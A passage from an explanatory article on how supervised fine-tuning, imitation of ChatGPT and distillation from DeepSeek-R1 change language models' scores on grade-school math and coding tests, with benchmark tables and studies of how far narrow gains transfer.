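# Fine-tuned and general-purpose language models on grade-school math and coding tests: why narrow gains do not transfer

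## What fine-tuning does, and what the math and coding tests measure

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Fine-tuning means training the model further on a comparatively small dataset, after a long first stage called pretraining. Developers fine-tune a model so that it answers questions instead of just continuing text, or so that it specialises in a field such as mathematics or programming. General-purpose models such as ChatGPT were fine-tuned on a wide mixture of tasks, while many smaller open models were fine-tuned on only one or two.

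Researchers have often measured how much ability fine-tuning adds with two tests that OpenAI published in 2021. GSM8K is a set of grade-school math word problems, and HumanEval is a set of short programming exercises. Fine-tuning on a modest dataset often raises a model's score on the test that the data resemble, but much less often on other kinds of task. The model can also sound more expert without getting more answers right.

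### From raw text to a base model

In pretraining, the training program feeds the network a huge amount of text. At each position, it compares the model's predicted probabilities with the actual next token, then adjusts the network's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make that token slightly more probable. The result is a base model. Given a question, a base model may answer it or may continue with more questions, since both continuations are common on the web.

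Models build up skill at arithmetic and programming during pretraining, before any fine-tuning. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a technical report on an open model, gives scores for 54 snapshots of the model taken during pretraining. The first five snapshots solved an average of 11.5% of GSM8K and 13.7% of HumanEval. The figures were 38.6% and 28.3% at about 1 trillion tokens, and 59.1% and 43.5% at about 4.2 trillion. Most of the GSM8K gain came by 2.5 trillion tokens, while the HumanEval score was still rising at the end.

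The kinds of text used in pretraining have also changed. In *No Second Run*, Cai, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe pretraining a model with about 30 billion weights on 11.8 trillion tokens. Web pages made up 48% of the mixture for the first 7 trillion tokens and 23% for most of the rest, as books, papers and question-answer pairs took their place. In a late stage of 100 billion tokens, question-answer pairs reached 32%. A base model of 2026 has therefore been trained on a lot of exercise-like text before anyone fine-tunes it, so it is harder than it was in 2021 to tell which abilities came from which stage of training.

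### Training after pretraining

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses pairs of a prompt and a model answer. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, give the standard loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. For a single pair it is

L(θ) = − Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where x is the prompt, yₜ is the t-th token of the given answer, and p_θ is the probability that the model with weights θ assigns to that token after the prompt and the earlier answer tokens. The dataset's loss is the average over all pairs.

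In each update, the training program runs a batch of prompts and answers through the network and computes the probability of each answer token given the correct earlier tokens. It then calculates, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. The tokens of the training answer become slightly more probable in that context and, since probabilities sum to one, the alternatives together become slightly less probable.

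This formula does not account for whether the answer is correct. Suppose the given answer contains "So 27 / 3 = 9", and the model gives "So" a probability of 0.05 and "9" a probability of 0.5. "So" adds 3.0 to the loss (the negative natural logarithm of 0.05) and "9" adds 0.7. The update pushes harder toward "So" than toward "9", although only "9" determines whether the answer is right. Some researchers have tried to fix this by giving tokens different weights. Yu and colleagues list many such variants, including one that computes the loss only on the final answer, not the written steps.

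The written steps that a model produces before its answer are called a chain of thought. In SFT for reasoning, each training answer consists of a chain of thought followed by the result. Long chains, which became usual around 2025, include checking and backtracking as well as straightforward calculation.

Continued pretraining trains a model to predict the next token in raw text from one field, typically billions of tokens, with no division into prompt and answer. For example, in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) used up to 20 billion tokens of Python code from GitHub in one set of experiments and up to 20 billion tokens from mathematical web pages in another.

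Reinforcement learning (RL), in the sense that matters here, dispenses with model answers. The model writes its own attempts at a problem, a program checks whether each final answer is correct, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, write the quantity to maximise as

J(θ) = E[r(x, y)] − β · E[log(p_θ(y | x) / p_ref(y | x))]

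Here r is the reward for attempt y at problem x. The other term penalizes the model for drifting from p_ref, usually the model before RL, and β sets the strength of the penalty. GRPO, a popular method, subtracts the average reward of a group of attempts from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed and the reward is 1 or 0, each success gets a weight of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the rewards provide no training signal, so this kind of RL needs a model that already succeeds occasionally.

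### GSM8K and HumanEval

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) introduced GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 math word problems that people wrote. Roughly 7,500 are for training, and the test set researchers now use has 1,319. Each problem takes two to eight steps, almost always using only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every one.

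Suppose a bakery fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each, sells 45 rolls in the morning and packs the rest into bags of 3. How many bags does it pack? The solution is 6 × 12 = 72, then 72 − 45 = 27, then 27 / 3 = 9. The grading program checks only whether the final number is 9. A clear solution with one slip that changes the answer gets no credit. A muddled solution that happens to end in 9 gets full credit, and Cobbe and colleagues noted that flawed reasoning does sometimes reach the correct answer.

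The problems are hard because they require several steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time, with independent errors, solves a two-step problem 90% of the time and an eight-step problem only 66% of the time. Writing out the steps still helps a great deal. When Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 6 billion weights to give the answer directly, it solved 5.2% of the test problems, compared with 20.6% when it wrote out its steps first. They also observed that models at the time could not recover from a mistake partway through a solution. Models have since gained a way to recover, by checking their work and backtracking in long chains of thought.

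*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 Python exercises. Each exercise gives the model a function's name, its arguments and a short description of what it should do, often with examples, and the model has to write the body. A program then runs the function against unit tests, an average of 7.7 per exercise, which compare its output with the expected output. The team wrote the exercises by hand because their training data came from GitHub, which already held solutions to many published problems.

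An invented item of this kind might look as follows:

```
def second_largest(nums):
    """Return the second-largest distinct value in nums,
    or None if there is none.
    >>> second_largest([4, 9, 7])
    7
    """
```

A tempting body is `return sorted(nums)[-2]`, which sorts the list and takes the last item but one. It gives 7 on the example. On `[5, 9, 9]`, however, it returns 9 where the description calls for 5, and on `[3]` it crashes. A correct body first removes duplicates:

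```
    vals = sorted(set(nums))
    return vals[-2] if len(vals) > 1 else None
```

If the hidden tests include either awkward list, the tempting version fails the exercise, however professional it looks. Chen and colleagues insisted on running the code because they found that an older grading method, which measured how much a program's text overlapped with a reference solution, often scored wrong programs higher than right ones.

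### Counting attempts, and what pass@k can reveal

Language models usually pick their tokens with some randomness, so two attempts at one problem can differ. Researchers therefore report pass@1, the share of problems that a single attempt solves, or pass@k, the share that at least one of k attempts solves. Simply making k attempts gives a noisy figure. Chen and colleagues instead generated n attempts per problem (200 in their case), counted the number c that passed, and averaged this expression over all problems:

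pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n are all failures. If 2 of 10 attempts pass, pass@1 is 0.2 and pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78. Calculating pass@5 directly from the observed success rate, as 1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵, gives about 0.67, but Chen and colleagues showed that this shortcut is biased.

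Pass@k also gives a rough way to distinguish elicitation from acquisition. Elicitation gets a model to use an ability it already has from pretraining, while acquisition gives it knowledge or an ability it lacked. If a base model solves a problem in 3 attempts out of 100 and its fine-tuned version in 60, the gain looks like elicitation. If the base model fails hundreds of times and the fine-tuned one succeeds regularly, the fine-tuned model has probably acquired something new. The boundary is not sharp. With a large enough k, a model can pass a test that asks only for a number by guessing, and an ability that appears once in a thousand attempts is of little use.

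Codex, which Chen and colleagues built, is a very clear case of acquisition. The small GPT models they tested without special training on code stayed near 0% on HumanEval, even with 100 attempts per problem. After training on 100 billion tokens of Python code, a version with 12 billion weights solved 28.8% of the problems at the first attempt and 70.2% within 100. Starting from a pretrained language model gave no better final result than starting from scratch, and they suggested that the large size of the code dataset may be the reason. They called the training on code fine-tuning, but the size and kind of the data made it continued pretraining.

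Fine-tuning on GSM8K's own 7,500 training problems had a different effect. Cobbe and colleagues trained their 6-billion-weight model on repeated passes through the data, and its accuracy on a single attempt kept rising. But the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 attempts peaked within the first few passes and then fell. The model had become more reliable on some problems but no longer solved some others even in 100 attempts, which looks more like fine-tuning narrowed its existing ability than added to it.

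### Harder tests, and how near the ceiling the old ones are

As scores rose, researchers added harder tests. MATH500 contains 500 problems from MATH, a collection of US high-school competition problems. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for strong high-school students. It has two papers a year with 15 questions each, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, which makes grading easy. *LiveCodeBench* (2024) introduced a programming test that uses problems from contest websites. Its maintainers keep adding new problems to reduce the chance that a model was trained on them.

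Cai and colleagues recently put six open base models, each with 26 to 35 billion weights, through identical SFT and compared them on all five tests. Gemma 4, Google's open model, came last on every test, so the table shows it separately.

| Test | Gemma 4 (% correct) | Other five models (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 93.8 | 94.6–96.0 |
| HumanEval | 85.0 | 91.4–95.4 |
| MATH500 | 84.8 | 96.4–98.4 |
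| LiveCodeBench, version 6 | 41.4 | 62.0–72.0 |
| AIME 2026 | 45.7 | 78.7–87.6 |

The best model on GSM8K gets 53 of 1,319 questions wrong. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that a little under 2% of their problems contain serious errors, which could account for as many as 26 of the 53 wrong answers. The best model on HumanEval fails about eight exercises. The untuned versions of the six models scored lower, between 68% and 93% on GSM8K, but under a much tighter limit on answer length, so one cannot attribute the whole difference to SFT.

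In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated from their fine-tuning results and estimated that a model would need 10¹⁶ weights, about 300,000 times as many as the models in the table, to solve 80% of GSM8K. They called the extrapolation naive, and it assumed that base models would stay the same. Base models have since improved. Hou and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with 7 billion weights, at 88.6% on GSM8K before they trained it. The same model scored 63.6% on MATH500 and 4.7% on AIME 2024.

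GSM8K and HumanEval no longer separate the best models from one another. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) cite HumanEval as a test on which the top systems score almost identically. For each of 60 tests, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best model by the statistical uncertainty of that gap. They counted a test as highly saturated if the result was below about 0.6, and 29 of the 60 were. The exact count depends on their decision to inflate the uncertainty for large tests, but the ranking of tests changed little when they varied how they did this.

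MATH500 is also approaching saturation. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) reports that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 publish no score on it, which may reflect saturation or a choice about what to advertise. Even AIME leaves little room for improvement. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) places the best models of 2025 at or near the human baseline.

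*Think Twice* (2026) reports scores for small base models ranging from about 22% to 82% on GSM8K, and from 0% to 7% on AIME 2026. GSM8K can still show gains in weak models, but strong models already score too close to the maximum to improve much. Finding no improvement on GSM8K after fine-tuning therefore means something different in 2026 than it did in 2023, when the open models under study got most of the questions wrong. Chance and leaked test questions can also shift a score.

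### How much data fine-tuning uses

The fine-tuning datasets in the experiments differ in size by factors of hundreds, and all are far smaller than the pretraining data. MetaMathQA, a popular math dataset, holds 395,000 question-answer pairs that GPT-3.5 produced by rewriting problems from the training portions of GSM8K and MATH. Magicoder-Evol-Instruct is a similar dataset for programming, for which GPT-4 made a set of exercises progressively harder. Imitation data are answers from a stronger model, such as ChatGPT, that researchers use to fine-tune a weaker one. Much of the early work started with LLaMA, the family of open models that Meta released in early 2023.

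| Data | Tokens | Relative to 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Magicoder-Evol-Instruct (SFT, code) | 73 million | 0.007% |
| MetaMathQA (SFT, math) | 103 million | 0.01% |
| ChatGPT imitation data (SFT, 2023) | 150 million | 0.015% |
| SFT by Cai and colleagues (2026) | 6.33 billion | 0.6% |
| Continued pretraining by Biderman and colleagues | up to 20 billion | 2% |
| Codex training by Chen and colleagues | 100 billion | 10% |
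| LLaMA pretraining (2023) | 1 to 1.4 trillion | 100–140% |
| Pretraining by Cai and colleagues (2026) | 11.8 trillion | 1,180% |

The amount of fine-tuning data considered small has grown. Cai and colleagues describe their SFT as lightweight, yet it used about sixty times as many tokens as MetaMathQA contains. Token counts can also include repeated data. Biderman and colleagues trained a model on MetaMathQA for sixteen passes, so it processed about 1.6 billion tokens but saw no new problems after the first pass. And a token of worked arithmetic presumably raises a GSM8K score more than a token of sports news does, so the percentages in the table are a poor guide to how much a score will change.

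The match between data and test matters at least as much as size. Data are on-target if they resemble the test that researchers use to judge the model, and off-target otherwise. MetaMathQA is on-target for GSM8K almost by construction and off-target for HumanEval. Researchers therefore need to check separately whether fine-tuning raises the score that the data were meant to raise and whether it raises anything else, either through transfer (gains on tasks unlike those in the data) or by supplying an ability that the base model lacked. Training on MetaMathQA and testing on GSM8K measures only the trained-for score. To test for transfer, researchers have to give the same model HumanEval too, and that score may fall, since further training can also cause forgetting, the loss of abilities the model had before.

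## Experiments that fine-tuned on ChatGPT conversations

People have asked ChatGPT for recipes, essays, business plans, code and much else, so a collection of its conversations is not focused on any one test. In early 2023 many developers hoped that this breadth would help. They fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers, and some reported that their models nearly matched ChatGPT. Vicuna's developers claimed that it reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality.

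In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested such claims by training their own imitation models. Human raters liked the models' answers about as much as ChatGPT's, but scores on math, coding and factual questions stayed flat or fell.

### The data and the tests

The researchers started from three base models: GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 1.5 billion weights, and two sizes of LLaMA, with 7 billion and 13 billion. They called their main dataset ShareGPT-Mix and collected it from three places:

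- about 50,000 conversations that users had posted on the website ShareGPT, after the removal of duplicates and non-English text
- about 27,000 ChatGPT answers from HC3, a collection that sets human and ChatGPT answers to the same questions side by side
- 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on public Discord servers

The researchers fine-tuned on subsets of the data ranging from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens, going through the data once. When they sorted 50 random ShareGPT requests by hand, about 16% asked for code, and they had no category for mathematics. The data therefore offered some practice at programming but probably not much at multi-step arithmetic.

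Two of the four benchmarks measured ability in math (GSM8K) and coding (HumanEval). The GSM8K prompt included six worked solutions as examples, and the HumanEval prompt included none. The other two benchmarks tested knowledge. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Natural Questions consists of questions with short factual answers, such as who sang a certain song, and an answer is counted as correct only if it matches the reference.

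About 70 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk rated answers to 255 prompts that were not in the training data. They saw two unlabelled answers, one from ChatGPT and one from an imitation model, and chose the better one or called a tie. Three workers judged each pair, and the majority decided. Gudibande and colleagues left out programming prompts because crowd workers could not reliably check code, so the ratings do not measure how well the models program.

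### High ratings and flat scores

Raters judged about 70% of the best imitation model's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. Because this figure includes ties, a model exactly as good as ChatGPT would score 50% plus half the share of ties, or 70% if raters called a tie 40% of the time. The researchers also used GPT-4 as a judge, and it chose ChatGPT's answers somewhat more often than the raters did. With both kinds of judge, adding imitation data soon stopped improving the ratings, while using a larger base model kept improving them.

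On the benchmarks, however, the 13-billion-weight model's scores stayed flat or fell on all four tests as the imitation data grew to 150 million tokens, and they remained far below ChatGPT's. Scores did rise steadily with the size of the base model. For math and code, starting from a bigger model helped more than using ten or a hundred times as many ChatGPT conversations.

### Why raters missed the difference

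Gudibande and colleagues measured how closely the imitation models copied ChatGPT's style by comparing each model's answer to a prompt with ChatGPT's answer. The last column of the table shows the same comparison between two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt, which gives a rough upper limit for any imitation model.

| Measure | LLaMA, no fine-tuning | 20M tokens | 80M tokens | 150M tokens | ChatGPT again |
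|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 67% | 81% | 83% |
| Ends with a summary when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 42% | 48% | 55% |
| Word overlap with ChatGPT's answer | 19.5 | 40.4 | 41.9 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Correlation with ChatGPT's answer length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

Most of the change came within the first 20 million tokens, which may be why the ratings levelled off early. By 150 million tokens, the model used lists almost as consistently as ChatGPT.

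In one example, ChatGPT and the imitation model were asked how one family of reinforcement learning algorithms improves on another. Both opened with an overview, listed the differences and closed with a summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct and the imitation model's was wrong throughout, but a reader who did not know the subject would have had trouble telling them apart.

Style is probably easy to learn under the SFT loss because thousands of training answers contain a numbered list or a confident opening, so repeated updates push the weights the same way. A particular fact or calculation, by contrast, may occur only once.

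This account is incomplete, however, because Gudibande and colleagues do not report how many of the 255 answers contained errors that the raters overlooked. The raters also judged answers to different questions from those in the benchmarks, so a model could write decent emails, deserve its high ratings and still fail at arithmetic.

*How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison and colleagues, 2023) provides better evidence that judges can prefer the weaker model. It compares many LLaMA models fine-tuned on 12 public datasets of requests and answers. One model had 7 billion weights and learned from a mixture of human-written and GPT-written answers, while another had 65 billion weights and learned only from human-written answers. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, and the small model won 48.6% of the time against 43.4% for the large one. On GSM8K, however, the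 small model scored 25% and the large one 60%. Expert annotators who judged whether each answer was acceptable on its own also favored the large model. Among the 13-billion-weight models, GPT-4's preferences correlated at 0.96 with the number of different tokens in a model's answers.

### Narrow datasets that did work

Gudibande and colleagues also built two datasets for specific tasks. For Natural Questions, they gave ChatGPT sample questions and had it write 6,000 similar ones with short answers. For summarization, they collected ChatGPT's summaries of 200,000 passages. They then tested the models on news articles and scored the models' summaries by word overlap with a reference summary.

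| Model and data | Natural Questions | News summaries |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, no fine-tuning | 17 | 22.1 |
| LLaMA 7B, ShareGPT-Mix | 10 | 28.7 |
| LLaMA 7B, targeted data | 22 | 29.2 |
| LLaMA 13B, no fine-tuning | 20 | 27.3 |
| LLaMA 13B, ShareGPT-Mix | 15 | 30.7 |
| LLaMA 13B, targeted data | 27 | 33.6 |
| ChatGPT | 31 | 39.9 |

Fine-tuning the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on 6,000 short question-answer pairs closed 7 of the 11 points between it and ChatGPT on Natural Questions, while fine-tuning on the far larger ShareGPT-Mix lowered its score by 5 points. This broader data did help with summaries, where form matters a great deal.

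The training probably elicited knowledge the model already had by teaching it to reply in a few words, since 6,000 pairs are unlikely to have contained many of the facts tested. The drop after ShareGPT-Mix may be the reverse effect, because a chatty answer can contain the right name and still fail to match the reference. Gudibande and colleagues attribute such drops to a conflict between conversational data and the format of the benchmarks.

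The experiments did not include imitation data targeted at GSM8K or HumanEval. They show that fine-tuning on broad ChatGPT conversations did not help with math and code, but they do not show what effect targeted data would have had.

### How well the evidence supports the explanation

The researchers attribute their results to pretraining. They argue that ChatGPT absorbed far more knowledge and ability from the web than LLaMA did, and that a fine-tuning set a thousand times smaller than the pretraining data cannot make up the difference. For the 13-billion-weight LLaMA, the fine-tuning set was about 6,700 times smaller. They think fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to bring out what it already knows, an idea close to the superficial alignment hypothesis. They advised developers of open models to work on better base models.

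The curves show that more of this particular mixture did not help and that a larger base model did. The conclusion that pretraining is the cause is an inference from those results. OpenAI has not disclosed ChatGPT's pretraining data, and it also fine-tuned ChatGPT on its own data, so some of ChatGPT's lead could come from that fine-tuning. Gudibande and colleagues also used size as a stand-in for the quality of a base model, but going from GPT-2 to LLaMA changes the pretraining data as well as the size.

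Wang and colleagues compared four base models, each with just under 7 billion weights, by fine-tuning them on the same mixture of human-written and GPT-written answers. The GSM8K scores are for a random sample of 200 questions.

| Base model | Pretraining tokens | GSM8K before → after | HumanEval pass@1 before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 180 billion | 3.0 → 13.5 | 0.6 → 5.2 |
| Pythia | 300 billion | 3.5 → 16.0 | 7.5 → 14.9 |
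| LLaMA | 1 trillion | 10.0 → 25.0 | 11.0 → 18.6 |
| LLaMA-2 | 2 trillion | 12.0 → 37.0 | 13.3 → 20.4 |

The models with more pretraining scored higher on both tests after fine-tuning. LLaMA and LLaMA-2 were only 2 points apart on GSM8K before fine-tuning and 12 points apart afterwards. The extra pretraining seems to have given LLaMA-2 an ability that was not visible in its base score and that fine-tuning brought out. The four models differ in more than their token counts, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the amount of pretraining, but it supports the emphasis on base models better than the original experiment does.

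The prediction about how much imitation data it would take to match ChatGPT has less support. In the first version of *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), which did not include GSM8K, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues called imitation a false promise and said that broadly matching ChatGPT *would* require enormous datasets. The conference version says that it *may* require them and that imitation falls short of its full promise. The softer wording fits the evidence, because no experiment used more than 150 million tokens.

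The authors list other reasons for caution. ChatGPT's training data may have contained some of the test questions, which would inflate its scores and make its lead over the imitation models look too large. It would not explain why the imitation models' own curves were flat. The authors also tried only supervised fine-tuning, and suggest that reinforcement learning guided by the stronger model might work better. They used whatever conversations were available, without selecting the most useful ones.

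### Other results from 2023 and 2024

Wang and colleagues partly contradict the finding on GSM8K. The table shows how LLaMA 13B did after fine-tuning on some of their datasets. The last column gives the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 judged it better than the older OpenAI model.

| Training data | GSM8K | HumanEval pass@1 | Preferred by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5 | 16.2 | – |
| ShareGPT conversations | 27.0 | 16.1 | 70.5 |
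| Baize (ChatGPT talking to itself) | 10.0 | 15.1 | 21.9 |
| Human-written chains of thought | 40.0 | 12.8 | 6.0 |
| Code-Alpaca (programming answers from a GPT-3.5 model) | 13.5 | 21.3 | 15.8 |
| Mixture of seven datasets | 40.5 | 21.2 | 56.5 |
| *ChatGPT, for comparison* | 76.0 | 72.2 | 83.6 |

Fine-tuning on ShareGPT conversations nearly doubled the GSM8K score, from 29 correct answers out of 200 to 54, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The HumanEval score did not change. The effect also depended on the base model. With the same data, a 7-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score stayed about the same (10.0% before, 9.5% after), while a 65-billion-parameter model improved from 50% to 59% on GSM8K and from 23.5% to 30.8% on HumanEval.

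It is unclear why Gudibande and colleagues saw no such gain at 13 billion weights. Their conversations came partly from the same website, but they mixed in other sources, filtered the data differently and trained for one pass instead of two. Neither team tested which of these differences mattered. The results for Baize show that training on ChatGPT conversations does not guarantee improvement. Its answers average 53 tokens, compared with 358 for ShareGPT, so they leave little room for worked steps. Wang and colleagues suspect that models trained on data with few chains of thought partly forget how to produce them.

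The results from training on chains of thought and on Code-Alpaca fit the pattern of narrow gains. With chains of thought, the GSM8K score rose by 25 points while HumanEval fell by 3. With Code-Alpaca, HumanEval rose by 5 points and GSM8K stayed about level. Of the models trained on a single dataset, the chain-of-thought model was the best at math, but GPT-4 almost never preferred its answers. In reply to Gudibande and colleagues, Wang and colleagues argued that imitation data can improve models significantly if it covers a wide enough range of skills, but they agreed that no existing dataset came close to producing another ChatGPT.

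Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, examined which tokens this kind of fine-tuning changes. They had a fine-tuned model write an answer and compared its token probabilities at each position with those of the base model. They tested both full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, and LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. After LoRA, LLaMA-2 7B differed from its base mainly in the first 5% of each sentence, where the average divergence between the two sets of probabilities was about 0.48, compared with 0.13 to 0.18 in the rest. Full fine-tuning changed the probabilities more throughout the sentence, with an average divergence of 1.08 at the start and 0.59 to 0.74 afterwards.

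The larger changes did not make the answers better. GPT-4 rated a model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples with LoRA as more factual than one fully fine-tuned on 326,000. Copying a style could also make answers less accurate. The team trained one model on 1,000 long, detailed answers and another on shortened versions of them. Four experts compared the two models' replies and found that in about a third of cases, the first model had lengthened its reply with made-up facts and the second had not.

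Ghosh and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on such data adds neither knowledge nor skills. Their case is reasonable for knowledge but weaker for skills, because they used no math or coding test with checkable answers and relied heavily on GPT-4's ratings. They warn against applying their findings to fine-tuning in general. Meta's own chat version of LLaMA-2 7B beat every model they fine-tuned from the same base. They attribute this to reinforcement learning or to better or more plentiful data.

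### The models distilled from DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used the same basic method, SFT on a stronger model's answers, and got far better results in math and code. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a large model that learned to write long chains of thought through reinforcement learning. DeepSeek then fine-tuned six smaller open models, from Alibaba's Qwen family and Meta's Llama family, on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with the large model. It did not use reinforcement learning on the six models afterwards. Training a small model on a larger one's output is called distillation.

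The data differed from ShareGPT-Mix in size, content and filtering. They totaled about 4.3 billion tokens, 29 times as many as Gudibande and colleagues used. Math and code made up 92% of those tokens, with 395,285 math examples averaging about 6,100 tokens each and 211,129 coding examples averaging about 7,400. For each reasoning problem, DeepSeek's team generated several solutions and kept only the correct ones, whereas Gudibande and colleagues had trained on ChatGPT's answers whether they were right or wrong.

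The table shows the results for single attempts. DeepSeek took the o1 scores from OpenAI's own reports.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| *General-purpose models* | | | |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 32.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 16.0 | 78.3 | 38.9 |
| OpenAI o1 (December 2024) | 79.2 | 96.4 | 63.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 65.9 |
| *Distilled models* | | | |
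| Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 37.6 |
| Llama 8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 39.6 |
| Qwen 14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 53.1 |
| Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 57.2 |
| Llama 70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 57.5 |

All six distilled models, including one with only 1.5 billion weights, beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on both math tests. The smallest solved about half as many coding problems as GPT-4o, even though a quarter of its training examples were code. It was built from a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics, which may explain some of the imbalance. The gains were also smaller on tests that depend more on knowledge. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the 7-billion-weight model scored 49.1% and GPT-4o scored 49.9%.

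GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were at a disadvantage because they answered without a long chain of thought. On a set of contest problems from 2024, DeepSeek-R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens per problem before answering, while GPT-4o's whole output averaged 711. Extra text alone is not enough. When Guo and colleagues gave GPT-4o 64 attempts at each AIME problem and took its most common answer, its score rose only from 9.3% to 13.4%. A model can notice and correct a mistake within a long chain, but not across separate short attempts. OpenAI's o1, a general-purpose model that does reason at length, outscored all six distilled models on all three tests, so the small models' lead was over general-purpose models that answered briefly.

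Leaked test questions probably don't explain gains this large, but they could have contributed. DeepSeek removed training text that shared ten-word sequences with the tests, but acknowledged that this method misses paraphrases.

Training on correct worked solutions from a stronger model made small models much better at competition math, and those above 10 billion weights much better at programming too, with far less data than pretraining requires. These results refute the broadest reading of the 2023 study, that imitation teaches a model only style. Imitation even beat large-scale reinforcement learning on AIME 2024. The 32-billion-weight Qwen base model reached 47.0% when DeepSeek's team applied reinforcement learning to it directly, while the distilled version reached 72.6%.

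These results are compatible with the narrower finding of 2023 that a broad mix of conversations does little for math and code. Gudibande and colleagues had already seen that training on targeted data improved results on Natural Questions. Their emphasis on base models also holds up. After fine-tuning on the same 800,000 examples, the Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights scored 28.9% on AIME, and the one with 32 billion scored 72.6%. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned six newer base models on a comparable amount of data, and five of them scored above 72.6% on the 2026 AIME.

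*DeepSeek-R1* does not compare the distilled models with their own base models over many attempts, so it is harder to tell whether they gained new abilities or got better at using ones they already had. Its results also do not show which change since 2023 mattered most, because DeepSeek made several at once: it used more data, chose problems closer to the tests, discarded wrong answers, trained on much longer solutions and started from stronger base models.

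## Experiments that varied the amount and kind of training data

Several teams changed fewer things at a time than DeepSeek did and measured the effect on the test that their training data resembled. Most of these experiments date from 2022 to 2024 and used base models much weaker than today's, so those models had far more room to improve on GSM8K and HumanEval.

### More examples of the same kind

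In *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning* (2023), Dong, Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA models with 7, 13 and 33 billion weights on increasingly large portions of three datasets. The math dataset, GSM8K RFT, has about 110,000 solutions to GSM8K's 7,500 training questions, roughly 15 per question. Code Alpaca has 20,000 programming exercises with answers, and ShareGPT has 86,000 exchanges with ChatGPT and other chatbots.

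| Portion | Math solutions | Programming exercises | Chatbot exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/256 | 430 | 78 | 336 |
| 1/64 | 1,720 | 312 | 1,344 |
| 1/16 | 6,883 | 1,251 | 5,378 |
| 1/4 | 27,535 | 5,005 | 21,515 |
| All | 110,142 | 20,022 | 86,060 |

The team trained a separate model on each portion, going through the data three times, and tested it on the matching benchmark (GSM8K, HumanEval or MT-Bench). MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-part conversations that GPT-4 grades out of 10.

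The math score rose steadily with the amount of data at all three model sizes. With the whole dataset, the models scored 49.1%, 51.4% and 57.9%, from smallest to largest. Chat quality, by contrast, emerged with roughly a thousand exchanges and improved only slowly after that. On HumanEval, the scores of the two smaller models fluctuated as the number of exercises increased, while the 33-billion-weight model gained a roughly equal amount each time the data grew fourfold.

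Dong and colleagues suggest that Code Alpaca's exercises differ from HumanEval's and that only the largest model could overcome the difference. Chance may also have affected the results. After training on all of Code Alpaca, the 13-billion-weight model scored 17.1% and the 7-billion-weight model 18.4%, a difference of two exercises out of 164. When the team tested the smallest model on MBPP, a collection of about 1,000 beginner-level Python problems, its score did rise with the amount of data.

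Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, drew similar curves for newer base models. They fine-tuned Llama-2 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B on up to 7,500 GSM8K training problems or up to 10,000 programming examples. For programming they tested with HumanEval+, which has the same exercises as HumanEval but many more unit tests. The scores closely followed a power law:

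P = a · D^(1/b)

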